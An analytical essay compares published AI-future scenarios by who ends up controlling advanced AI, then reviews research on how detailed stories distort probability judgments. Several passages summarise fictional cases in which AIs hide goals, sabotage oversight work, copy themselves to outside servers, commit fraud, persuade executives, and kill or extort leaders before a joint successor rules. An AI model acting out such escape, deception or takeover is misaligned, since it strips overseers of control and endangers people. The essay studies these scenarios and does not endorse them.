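In Silicon blackmail, one of the Centre for Future Generations' endings, five American companies dominate the AI market. After a wave of fake videos and images targeting the President and his allies, AI executives urge him to restrict powerful open models, which anyone can download. He issues an order that effectively stops cloud providers from hosting the training of large open models, and claims it applies abroad too. The five companies also dominate cloud services, phone software and office programs, so by 2028 European businesses have few alternatives. The three companies that still operate in the EU hint they will leave unless it weakens its rules. The European Commission refuses, and the companies start pausing their services.

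The ending leaves this dispute unresolved. The companies effectively control the AI and can do Europe a lot of damage, but they can't make the Commission obey.

In the other ending of the same scenario, The agent economy, a European company trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. The American companies' lobbying then fails. One carries out its threat to leave, and the other four stay. The American companies' AI is about as impressive in both endings, so their power over Europe depends mostly on whether customers can go elsewhere.

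Control is more concentrated in Transformation Economy, from the Government Office for Science, where only two American companies can afford to train the leading systems and open models are about 18 months behind. The US government influences the companies but doesn't own them. Their AI mostly does what its operators intend, so the companies actually control it, at least in 2030. The office adds that the United States could later nationalise them, which would transfer control of the AI to the government without any change in the technology.

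None of these scenarios shows who is in charge inside the companies. Control by "two companies" could mean control by two chief executives, two boards, or a larger number of managers and engineers who can refuse orders. Kastner's story about an AI company's chief executive depends entirely on which of these is the case.

### Governments, alone or together

Governments gain control in these scenarios when their leaders come to see AI as a weapon or a danger. In Arms race, from the Centre for Future Generations, the fictional company FrontierAI shows American security officials a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The President starts a secret project with the three leading companies and runs it in government-owned datacentres. FrontierAI wants to be the only partner, but the President includes its rivals to speed up the work. China forms a consortium of its companies and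 the state.

Owning the datacentres gives both governments more than formal authority, but they could still lose control. In the "Hot war" ending, China lands troops on Taiwan. Both sides have largely automated their command structures, and their systems retaliate within seconds with hardly any human oversight. Commanders leave more and more decisions to the AI. The story stops in 2028 with the two countries close to nuclear war, so it doesn't show who controls advanced AI afterwards.

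In Multipolar world, China blockades Taiwan instead. After a nuclear standoff, the two governments pause some of their military AI programmes and accept outside auditors. The EU helps to run the inspections, then argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand and needs advanced AI of its own. The world ends up with three blocs, with the EU as the third power. The Centre for Future Generations says its team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but added this ending because of feedback suggesting that countries might act more cautiously.

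The turning point of the Diplomacy scenario is a small disaster in late 2027. A user tells FrontierAI's new system, Nova, to make quick profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova copies itself to servers outside the company's control and collects about $140,000, mainly through fraud and theft. The escape matters much more than the money because it moves AI safety to the top of diplomatic agendas.

In the ending called Licensed utopia, researchers then find a reliable way to detect whether an AI is being deceptive, and the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Companies need a licence to build advanced AI, pay a 25% tax on it and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each year the member countries review the limit on how capable AI may be, and they can raise it only with a supermajority.

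This gives smaller countries a vote they don't have in *AI 2040*, where only the United States and China set the limit. But a few licensed companies still hold the models. When the EU proposes moving the models into secure public datacentres, the companies and other governments resist, arguing that they would lose too much innovation.

If alignment research falls behind, the result is Unstable pause. The American and Chinese governments have already agreed not to let companies release more capable models, but each allows development to continue in private. In 2031, FrontierAI's chief executive urges a new President to reconsider, and the President approves a one-year trial inside classified government datacentres. Beijing does the same within days. Both governments say the trials are meant to build confidence, but their generals treat them as a race.

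### AIs behind human officials

In Take-Off, the most extreme of the British scenarios, the people with formal authority over the leading AI lack effective control of it. The leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, which decides who may use the best systems. The government gets them first, America's closest intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits longer still. But the leading AI acquired hidden goals during training, resists human control, and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss such concerns because of the race with China and because every fix appears to work.

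By 2030 this AI has significant control over critical systems, and humans nearly always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. It hasn't openly seized power, but the Government Office for Science says in its outlook to 2040 that such a system could go to extreme lengths to keep or increase its power.

The Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario reaches a similar point. In 2028 the President worries about how much power the company FrontierAI has, and asks its chief executive to let the public use Pantheon, the company's leading system. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him, though officially the two humans made the decision. By 2030 people in leadership roles mostly approve what AIs recommend.

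The scenario then splits according to what the AIs want. In *The cognitive revolution*, they keep people healthy and prosperous and regularly consult them, though they no longer act only in humanity's interest. Nobody has seized power, but humans have much less of it. In *Loss of control*, most of the advanced AIs were never aligned. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. The AIs extort some of the survivors, and the new leaders all support a rapid expansion of robotics.

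These AIs have conflicting goals and fear destroying one another, so they agree to build a joint successor called Descendent, which then rules alone. Some of its predecessors cared about people, so it leaves humans comfortable safe zones that together are about the size of North America. By 2196 only 220 million people are left.

These scenarios end in different years, which can change who seems to end up in control. If the centre's Take-off story had stopped in early 2030, it would have had a single ending, with people in senior jobs approving the AIs' decisions. The British Take-Off does stop in 2030, and its misaligned AI might later do what the AIs do in Loss of control. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) covers ten more years than the British set.

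### Many people at once

Both AI Pathways scenarios leave humans in control in 2035. In the tool AI pathway, people develop powerful systems with limited agency, which assist them and don't pursue goals on their own. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, people speed up technologies that help them protect themselves and cooperate without relying on one central authority.

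The authors, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, interviewed experts and revised the scenarios after several rounds of feedback. The Foresight Institute says they chose these two futures because much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence, short timelines or centralised control. Each pathway is meant to be plausible under specific conditions, and the Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the pathways as "not predictions or endorsements". Humans therefore stay in control in both scenarios mostly because of what the authors set out to explore.

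Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, contributed to the d/acc pathway. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) points out that people could also develop defensive technology without caring whether it is decentralised or democratic. Central control for the sake of safety has a lasting appeal to some people. He gives the example of an imagined world where everyone wears a surveillance device called a "freedom tag". Such a society might be as well protected as one that followed the d/acc pathway, but far fewer people would hold power in it.

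In the two institutional sets, spreading AI widely is less certain to spread control. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, FrontierAI trains a model with five times the compute of any public model. In the ending called A bright winter, the result is disappointing, investors leave, and cheap open models help make AI widely accessible. In the ending called Decentralised mayhem, the training succeeds. Four months later a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a research group soon removes its safeguards without making it less capable. After a wave of cyberattacks, governments ban the publication of large models and small businesses have to pay companies with closed models for protection, so power returns to governments and large companies.

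In Open Frontier, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, open models nearly catch up with closed ones. Anyone can run them, though few countries can shape how they are developed. Many countries become less dependent on the United States, but most of those outside America and Europe now use Chinese systems, so China sets the standards in practice and gains political influence.

These stories don't show that open models usually cause chaos, since the centre deliberately left out the combination without large-scale misuse.

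### The scenarios side by side

The endings of *AI 2027* split over a committee's 6–4 vote. The Centre for Future Generations scenarios split over whether a training run succeeds, how American and European policy on open models develops, whether alignment research keeps up, whether China invades or blockades Taiwan, and what goals the AIs already have. None of these splits depends on a vote like the one in *AI 2027*, so a small group of insiders seems much less decisive in the centre's scenarios.

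The table gives the year in which each story stops, leaving aside epilogues and outlooks.

| Source | Scenario or ending | Who controls advanced AI at the end | Decisive step | Who has little say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | A bright winter (2029) | Many companies and users | A huge training run disappoints | Startups that relied on investors' enthusiasm |
| | Decentralised mayhem (2029) | Nobody fully; governments and closed-model companies gain influence | Researchers remove an open model's safeguards | Small businesses |
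| | The agent economy (2028) | Large US companies, with European and open competitors | Europe trains a competitive model | China's companies |
| | Silicon blackmail (2028) | Five US companies | US limits on open models leave customers few alternatives | European governments and customers |
| | Licensed utopia (2032) | Treaty members set limits; licensed companies hold the models | Researchers learn to detect deception | Countries outside the treaty |
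| | Unstable pause (2031) | The US and Chinese governments, with their companies | Both approve limited trials of research AIs in secure datacentres | Outside scientists |
| | Hot war (2028) | Unresolved | China invades Taiwan | Human commanders, increasingly |
| | Multipolar world (2029) | Blocs led by the US, China and the EU | A nuclear standoff leads to inspections | Companies that want to sell advanced AI |
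| | The cognitive revolution (2032) | AIs that consult humans | People come to trust the AIs' advice | Most citizens |
| | Loss of control (2032) | Misaligned AIs, then their joint successor | The AIs kill, replace or extort leaders | All humans |
| Government Office for Science | Slow Burn (2030) | Several companies, with people supervising the AI | Progress slows | AIs, which get limited autonomy |
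| | Open Frontier (2030) | Many companies and countries | Open models nearly catch up | Western regulators, over Chinese systems |
| | Augmented Growth (2030) | Several US companies, under government influence | Incidents lead allies to agree on safety standards | Countries with no leading AI company |
| | Transformation Economy (2030) | Two US companies | No one else can afford the largest training runs | Countries that depend on US companies |
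| | Take-Off (2030) | Officially a US partnership; in practice, increasingly a misaligned AI | People dismiss warnings during a race with China | The public and middle powers such as Britain |
| Foresight Institute | Tool AI (2035) | People who use AI as a tool | Developers limit the AI's agency | Autonomous AIs |
| | d/acc (2035) | Many groups and institutions | Defensive and cooperative technology spreads | Central authorities |

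### Who is missing?

No single human rules in any of these 17 outcomes. The only sole ruler is Descendent, an AI. The institutions asked how many developers there would be and how well the AI would behave. They didn't treat control within a developer as a separate variable, so a chief executive who secretly took over a company could leave most of their answers unchanged. This is a simpler explanation for the lack of a human dictator than the institutions thinking one implausible, though they may think that too.

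A Chinese company or government with a clear lead is missing from the scenarios too. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out one combination in which a single developer is at least a year ahead of everyone, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese counterpart, and no international agreement exists. These conditions contradict each other if the leader is American. Taken literally, however, "less than a year ahead" also describes an American developer that has fallen behind, so the rule also excludes a consistent scenario in which a Chinese company leads by at least a year. The British set raises the possibility that China overtakes America, but only in its outlook to 2040.

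Legislatures have little influence, as in *AI 2027*. In the centre's Arms race, Congress questions officials and chief executives and learns almost nothing. The Government Office for Science deliberately left any policy action by the UK government out of its scenarios so that officials could test their own policies against each one. Britain's weakness in these scenarios is therefore partly a starting assumption, not a forecast that its government will do nothing.

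A scenario's intended readers may also affect who has a large role in it. The EU trains models, resists blackmail and inspects datacentres in scenarios by a European think tank, but achieves almost nothing in *AI 2027*. The think tank may know more about Europe, or it may have given the EU a larger role because it was writing for European policymakers.

### Why isn't counting scenarios like polling experts?

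AIs run the world in two of the centre's ten endings. The centre gave each of its five scenarios two endings, and would have done so however likely its team thought Take-off was, so this share doesn't mean that its experts put the chance of AIs running the world at 20%.

Institutions also choose scenarios to cover a range of different futures. If every expert at a workshop thought that two American companies would probably dominate, the organisers would need only one scenario about that outcome and could use the rest for less likely futures. As a set covers more of the possibilities, the share of its scenarios that show a given outcome becomes a worse guide to how likely anyone thinks that outcome is.

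In the key findings of the British set, the Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain "highly concentrated" towards 2030. Although the office says its recurring themes are not predictions, this sentence is much better evidence of its view than the set's average distribution score, which suggests a fairly even balance. The scores are 3, 5, 3, 1 and 2, an average of 2.8 on a scale where 1 is the most concentrated. The Centre for Future Generations similarly gives its scenarios no probabilities but calls futures without major disruption "unlikely" in its summary.

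Editing can also change the count. In 2023 the British set had two scenarios that covered the risk of misaligned AI. The 2026 version merges them into one, Take-Off, partly because they overlapped. Although fewer scenarios cover the risk, the office now warns that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention.

People who use the scenarios can shift the balance again. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care wanted to plan for advanced AI, so it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This left out Open Frontier, the one scenario in which many companies and countries compete on nearly equal terms. As a side effect, control is more concentrated in the three scenarios the department kept, which have an average distribution score of 2.

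Even if each scenario were its authors' best guess, the guesses would not be independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, advised the Centre for Future Generations. So did Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote *AI National Security Scenarios*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs advised on both the European and the British scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek contributed to the British scenarios and the tool AI pathway. Advisers don't necessarily endorse the results, but they can carry ideas and objections from one project to another.

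The Centre for Future Generations explicitly took inspiration from Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, and used the compute projections of *AI 2027* as an upper limit for most of its yearly estimates. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's compute grows by a factor of 3.4 each year, while the centre's growth factors start between 2.5 and 3.5, depending on the scenario, and then decline. The centre's researchers also belonged to the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Members met regularly to criticise one another's work.

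Other similarities are harder to trace. In both Loss of control and *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs settle their differences by designing a joint successor. The British Take-Off shares several elements with *AI 2027*, including a leak about a misaligned AI, a government partnership with the leading developer and a China that is close behind. Take-Off doesn't list *AI 2027* among its references. The writers may have picked up these ideas from reviewers or general discussion, or reached them through their own reasoning. The similarities would count as independent support only if the writers reasoned their way to them.

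A standard formula shows how quickly shared influences reduce the value of extra opinions. If *n* experts make equally reliable estimates, and any two estimates have a correlation of *r*, their average is as informative as that of this many independent experts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more experts of the same kind could never raise it above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI scenarios, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Criticism within a network can improve each scenario while making them more alike.

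The writers' different purposes also make counts of scenarios hard to interpret. The Foresight Institute picked futures that it thought others had neglected. Astral Codex Ten calls Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, "a wish list". A rise in the number of hopeful scenarios might mean that experts had become more optimistic, or that they had become alarmed and started looking for alternatives.

A real poll would give every author the same question and the same list of answers. The question could be who will have effective control of the most capable AI at the end of 2032. In a related effort, the Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about important milestones in its two pathways, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. This format lets forecasters call a milestone improbable even if they find the story around it convincing. Their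 answers would still be correlated if most of them had read the same scenarios.

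## Does a detailed story make an actor's rise seem likelier than it is?

Adding a detail to a story can't make the whole story more likely to come true, and usually makes it less likely. But psychologists have found that a well-chosen detail often leads people to think an outcome is more likely. Their experiments were about elections, floods, crimes and illnesses, so applying the findings to the chief executives, committees and AIs in AI scenarios is an inference.

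### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. "A whistleblower goes to the press and a joint committee takes control of the leading AI" can't be more likely than "a joint committee takes control of the leading AI". This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not the two events are connected. People who rate the longer description as more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

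For a longer chain of events, one multiplies the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a company head can gain control by a route with five steps:

1. The company gets well ahead of its rivals.
2. Training reliably gives its AI the goals that the trainers intend.
3. The company head has the AI secretly trained to serve him.
4. Nobody finds out.
5. The AI protects his position when the government steps in.

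If each of the five steps has a probability of 80%, the whole route has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one likely, even though the whole route is unlikely.

The 33% applies only to this route, so the company head's total chance is at least 33% and could be much higher. Readers can therefore also underestimate an outcome if they judge it by one detailed story. For example, AI could take over without the biological weapons that end *AI 2027*, and in a year other than 2030, so the improbability of the full story is not a good reason to dismiss AI takeover.

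The online essay *Burdensome Details* applies the conjunction rule to futurists. It presents an imagined story about an arms race and asks how the futurist knows that the country involved will be China. The question is fair if the futurist is predicting China's role. If "China" only stands for some strong rival, the detail doesn't make the underlying claim less likely, but readers may still remember the story as one about China.

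### What happens when a story supplies a cause or a motive?

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers affect less than they would an ordinary average.)

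Tversky and Kahneman got similar answers in 1983 when they asked 245 undergraduates about several events, again showing different versions to different people. The students put the probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

The effect of a motive is especially relevant to stories about power. Tversky and Kahneman described a Mr P., a mild-mannered and secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked 171 students to rank the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. One option for half the students was that he had killed an employee, and for the other half it was that he had killed an employee to prevent him from talking to the police. The motive rules out killings for any other reason, so it can only lower the probability.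 But 50% of the students who read about the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who did not. In similar problems, a motive tended to have this effect if it was reasonable, fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind at once.

An extra detail has less influence if it is unrelated to the outcome. In one experiment, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described an unrelated man, 29% made the same error.

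Details about character can also mislead. In the best-known problem, Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman replaced the description with "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. So early scenes that show a chief executive as ambitious and secretive might make a later seizure of power look more likely, even if the writer invented those scenes to prepare for it.

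Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the cause and effect are together. The first probability is usually higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. Readers of a scenario may do something similar. By late 2027 in *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI is designing its own successor and running the company's security, and it is easy to believe that such an AI would gain control. Readers may then carry some of this confidence into their estimate of how likely AI takeover is today, which also depends on whether the earlier events will happen.

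### Did the participants really make a mistake?

In the experiments on diplomatic relations and floods, each participant saw only one version, so no individual broke the conjunction rule. Forecasters who had not thought of an invasion of Poland also learned of a possible cause from the longer version. The two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but the group that saw the shorter version may have been further from the truth because it overlooked a cause. Similarly, a reader who worries more about secret loyalties after reading Kastner's story about a chief executive may have been too complacent before.

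Another objection, from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, is that people may not understand "probable" in the mathematical sense. In conversation, a probable story can mean one that is coherent or well supported. Tversky and Kahneman considered several such misunderstandings, but they had seen the same errors when they asked students to bet on rolls of a die without using the word "probability". Many students bet on a sequence of six rolls instead of a sequence of five, although the longer sequence contained the shorter one and so could win only if the shorter one did too.

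The errors also did not come simply from misreading "both over 55 and had a heart attack" as "had a heart attack, if over 55". Students who had committed the fallacy gave an average estimate of 45% for the first, while a separate group asked about the second gave 59%.

The wording of the question still matters a great deal. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had heart attacks and were also over 55. Of the students, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate was 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. This partly supports Gigerenzer, since most people can apply the rule when the question helps them picture separate cases. Scenario readers rarely get such help, because they see only one future.

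The experiments also can't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary reading. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed the problems to produce it. They point out that a detailed forecast can be more useful than a vague one that is more likely to come true.

### Outcomes that are easy to imagine

Imagining an event may raise a person's estimate of its likelihood, even without a new cause. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, participants imagined either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and this made them judge the outcome they had imagined more likely.

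Earlier studies had found that explaining a possible event makes it seem more likely, perhaps because people form causal connections as they explain it. Carroll suggested a simpler reason, that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. If Carroll is right, readers could reject a scenario's account of how a committee gains control and still think this outcome more likely than they did before, because they can now picture a committee in charge.

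In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) extended this idea to whole sequences of events. They proposed that people often judge an outcome by running something like a mental simulation, and that the outcome seems more probable the more easily the simulation reaches it. On this account, the best scenarios connect the present to the ending through a series of unsurprising events. A scenario is especially satisfying when the reader could not see a path at first, because the intermediate steps then make the ending seem more probable.

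From informal observations, Kahneman and Tversky suggested that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. Judging scenarios this way would lead to serious errors. The weakest link in the company head's route has a probability of 80%. A hypothetical two-step route with probabilities of 90% and 50% has a weaker link, so it may look less plausible. But its overall probability is 45%, against 33% for the company head's longer route.

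Writing out the details can, as Kokotajlo hopes, make people take seriously a possibility they had dismissed because they couldn't see how it might happen. It doesn't show that the possibility is likely, because a long series of events can be plausible at each step and still be unlikely as a whole. Kahneman and Tversky warned that plans are especially prone to this problem, since a plan is a series of plausible steps that many different surprises could ruin. The warning applies to *AI 2040* and the "scenario scrutiny" behind it.

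Kahneman and Tversky also offered two hypotheses that they said lacked research. One was that people who judge probability through scenarios will favour outcomes that follow from dramatic events and underestimate those that result from slow, incremental change. The other was that people will favour an outcome with one plausible path over an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose Congress could gain influence over advanced AI in five independent ways, each with a 10% probability. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This is higher than the 33% for the company head's route, even though none of the five would make a convincing story by itself.

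### What do people change when they imagine another ending?

Kahneman and Tversky reported some early results on how people imagine alternatives to a past event. They told 123 students about Mr Jones, who died when a drugged teenager drove a truck into his car at a junction, and asked them to complete his family's thought, "If only...". Depending on the version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home or had left work early. The students tended to change the unusual detail back to what was normal, and many imagined him driving through an amber light instead of braking. None wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier.

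The students also focused on the person whose point of view they took. In a version with more information about the teenager, 68% of those who answered for his relatives removed him from the scene, usually by keeping the car keys from him. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned the teenager.

If readers of *AI 2027* think in the same way, they will attribute the race ending to the 6–4 vote and imagine two committee members changing sides. They will be less likely to imagine AI research going 20% more slowly, or rival companies owning a little more compute, though either could matter as much. The committee would then seem more decisive than it is across the wider range of futures the authors considered. Readers who follow the White House's discussions would similarly look for things the President could have done differently, and pay less attention to choices by chip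 makers or foreign governments that are described in only a sentence or two.

### How much does it matter who is on the list?

A story about one actor mentions some possibilities and leaves others out. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. On this theory, an outcome seems more likely when a description lists specific ways it could happen, and less likely when the description details the alternatives.

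Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by giving 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices and three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave the same possibilities, now split into the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", a total of 69%.

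The same could happen in a survey about AI. If the options were "the AI itself", "a joint committee" and "someone else", readers of *AI 2027* would recognise the first two and might give too little probability to the third. Naming a chief executive, a president, a foreign government and a legislature instead of "someone else" would probably raise the total for those four. But if a survey splits human control into six options and lists AI takeover as a single option, people may give human control too much probability in total.

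In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of just one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should total 100%, but the averages totaled 164%. Scenario readers' estimates could also add up to more than 100% if each reader read a story about a different ruler and estimated only that ruler's chances.

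People don't seem to overestimate every outcome they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with 149 medical students and the same patient. Half estimated his chance of surviving the hospital stay, and half his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Overestimation seems to arise when people weigh one specific outcome against vague alternatives.

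This finding doesn't always hold. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that estimates for two complementary possibilities can add up to more or less than 100%. So even a question with only two answers, such as whether humans or AIs will have control, may still have this problem.

Lists can change decisions as well as estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache who had been taking steroids for years. When the description listed only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students would have ordered a brain scan. When it also listed several more serious conditions, 32% would have, though the symptoms were the same. An official who has read only about a rogue AI might similarly neglect protections against a disloyal chief executive, and the reverse could happen to one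 who has read only Kastner's story.

### Do several scenarios solve the problem?

Consultants often recommend working through several scenarios to counter overconfidence, because people who imagine many futures should be less sure of any one of them. The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested this by having specialists in politics consider scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in a post about Tetlock's book on expert judgment (Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%.

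If the exercise inflated every estimate by the same proportion, dividing each by 1.58 would correct the total, and a 40% estimate would fall to about 25%. But the most vivid scenarios may have gained the most, in which case no single divisor would correct every estimate. The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and generally predict better. Unexpectedly, the effect was strongest among foxes who specialised in the region, while hedgehogs were protected by their scorn for odd possibilities. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to reject accounts of how history could nearly have gone differently.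 This resistance doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an expert who is sure that governments always control powerful technology will dismiss a story about a company head however good it is.

Scenario exercises can be part of successful training if people also learn to keep their probabilities consistent. Tetlock later helped to run a forecasting tournament that lasted several years. *Better forecasting*, by Collins, reports that some participants were trained in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios, in both cases for less than an hour a year. The scenario training taught them to explore their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Collins says there is limited evidence that training helps people overcome their biases, and calls this programme a rare exception.

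Tetlock does not reject scenarios. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes an article in which he and the forecasting expert J. Peter Scoblic say that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts are too narrow. A set of scenarios can help a reader consider more possible rulers, and the reader can then assign probabilities to them as a separate step. Sets such as those from the Centre for Future Generations and the Government Office for Science leave that step to their users.

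### Which candidates for control are likely to benefit?

In Kastner's story, the chief executive takes over because he expects the government to push him aside. This motive is reasonable and fairly likely in itself, and many readers would not have thought of it. Tversky and Kahneman found that giving a motive of this kind raised people's estimates of how likely an event was. The takeover also depends on only a few decisions by one person, which makes it easy to imagine.

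A president has similar advantages, and a committee has some of them if its members argue and vote. A legislature is harder to picture because it has hundreds of members with different motives, and its influence over AI could come from hearings, budgets, lawsuits it makes possible or a split among the people in charge. Markets have no motive. In *The agent economy*, customers limit the American AI companies because they can go elsewhere. Millions of purchases may restrain a company more than any official does, but no single purchase is a turning point in the story.

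Gradual loss of control to AI is a mixed case. Much of the AI's rise in *AI 2027* is slow and undramatic, but Agent-4 has a goal and a plan, so readers can follow it as one character's scheme. A future in which people hand over decisions to many different AIs, none of which seeks power, might be just as likely, but it would be harder to imagine. If the hypothesis about slow change is correct, readers will underestimate this kind of AI control more than the kind in *AI 2027*.

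We can't infer from these advantages whether readers end up too confident in any particular candidate. Someone who had never considered AI takeover may start with an estimate of its likelihood far below what the evidence supports, and a vivid story could bring that estimate closer to the truth. The same story might lead a reader who already took the danger seriously to overestimate it.

### How could someone test this on AI scenarios?

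A direct test would randomly assign people to read the race ending of *AI 2027*, its slowdown ending, Kastner's story, an essay or nothing. The essay would make the same arguments as the slowdown ending but have no characters, dates or scenes. Everyone would then imagine 100 possible futures and divide them among the same list of actors. If readers of the slowdown ending gave the committee more futures than readers of the essay did, the story form would be the likely reason. If those two groups agreed with each other but differed from the people who had read nothing, the arguments would explain the difference. Asking everyone again a month later could show whether the effect lasts.

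The effect of real scenarios on readers is hard to guess because they are so long. The experiments on causes and motives used descriptions of a few sentences, while *AI 2027* takes hours to read and has footnotes that compare alternatives and describe uncertainties. Readers might become more absorbed in a story over that time, or they might find more reasons to disagree.

Scenario writers could run a simpler test on themselves, since they spend far longer imagining their stories than readers do. A team could estimate each candidate's chance of controlling advanced AI before the first draft and again after the last, then check whether the estimate rose for the actor it wrote about. It would still have to work out how much of any increase came from new arguments and how much from months of picturing the same ending.

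## Which habits of scenario writing favour some actors over others?

Scenario writers decide how many companies to include, how fast events move and where the story splits. These choices make a story easier to follow, but they also make some candidates for control look stronger than others, often for reasons unrelated to what the writer expects to happen. Readers can judge only the actors who have a role in the story, and laboratory experiments suggest that vivid detail may then sway their judgment.

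### One company and nameless leaders

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain and leaves its American rivals unnamed and three to nine months behind. CFG does something similar with FrontierAI, which appears in several of its scenarios. A single leader helps any actor who could gain power by capturing one organisation. A chief executive has to corrupt only one company's training, a president has to take over only one company, and a misaligned AI has to deceive only one safety team. If five companies were equally strong, each of these actors would have to succeed several times or stop the other companies. Customers and employees could also move to a competitor.

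The best defence of following only the leading company is that a small lead may become a large one. In AI 2027, AIs make OpenBrain's algorithmic research ten times as fast by June 2027. A company that reached this speed a month before its rival would make about ten months of ordinary progress in that month, so a writer might not miss much by ignoring the rival. But the rival would reach the same speed a month later, so the defence works only if the leader can do something decisive during that month.

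Scenario writers also tend to identify actors by office rather than as individuals. The President in *AI 2027* has no name, party or record, so readers are likely to imagine a typical president who follows the incentives of the job. This helps presidents and joint committees look dependable. It also leaves out character, which may matter most in a possible usurper. Kastner's chief executive takes over because Kastner wrote him as hungry for power, and nobody can say how likely that is for chief executives in general.

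*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an AI Futures Project post about testing policies by writing stories, recommends asking whether every actor is doing what best serves its interests. A commenter replied that this test fails when a president acts on ego or whim, and suggested that a televised insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy. Another commenter, on Astral Codex Ten, asked which president could make the deal in *AI 2040*, given that only Nixon could have opened relations with China.

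Scenario writers have reasons to leave leaders unnamed. Any president, whatever their character, would command the armed forces and have emergency powers over industry, and a named villain would lead many readers to dismiss the story as partisan. Writers may also not know who will be in office, but that is a better excuse for *AI 2040*, where the deal comes after the 2028 election, than for *AI 2027*, which is mostly set during the term of the president in office when it came out.

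### Decisive meetings and a timetable of months

The endings of *AI 2027* split over a committee vote, and Veld's story about competing AIs depends on a president's choice between two companies. Scenes like these make small groups look powerful, while slower causes get less attention. In April 2027, six months before the vote, the general attitude at OpenBrain is that its safety methods seem to work and that anyone who disagrees must prove it. Nobody formally decides this, but it affects how much evidence the worried researchers will need in October. If the story had split in April, the company's culture would have looked decisive instead of its committee.

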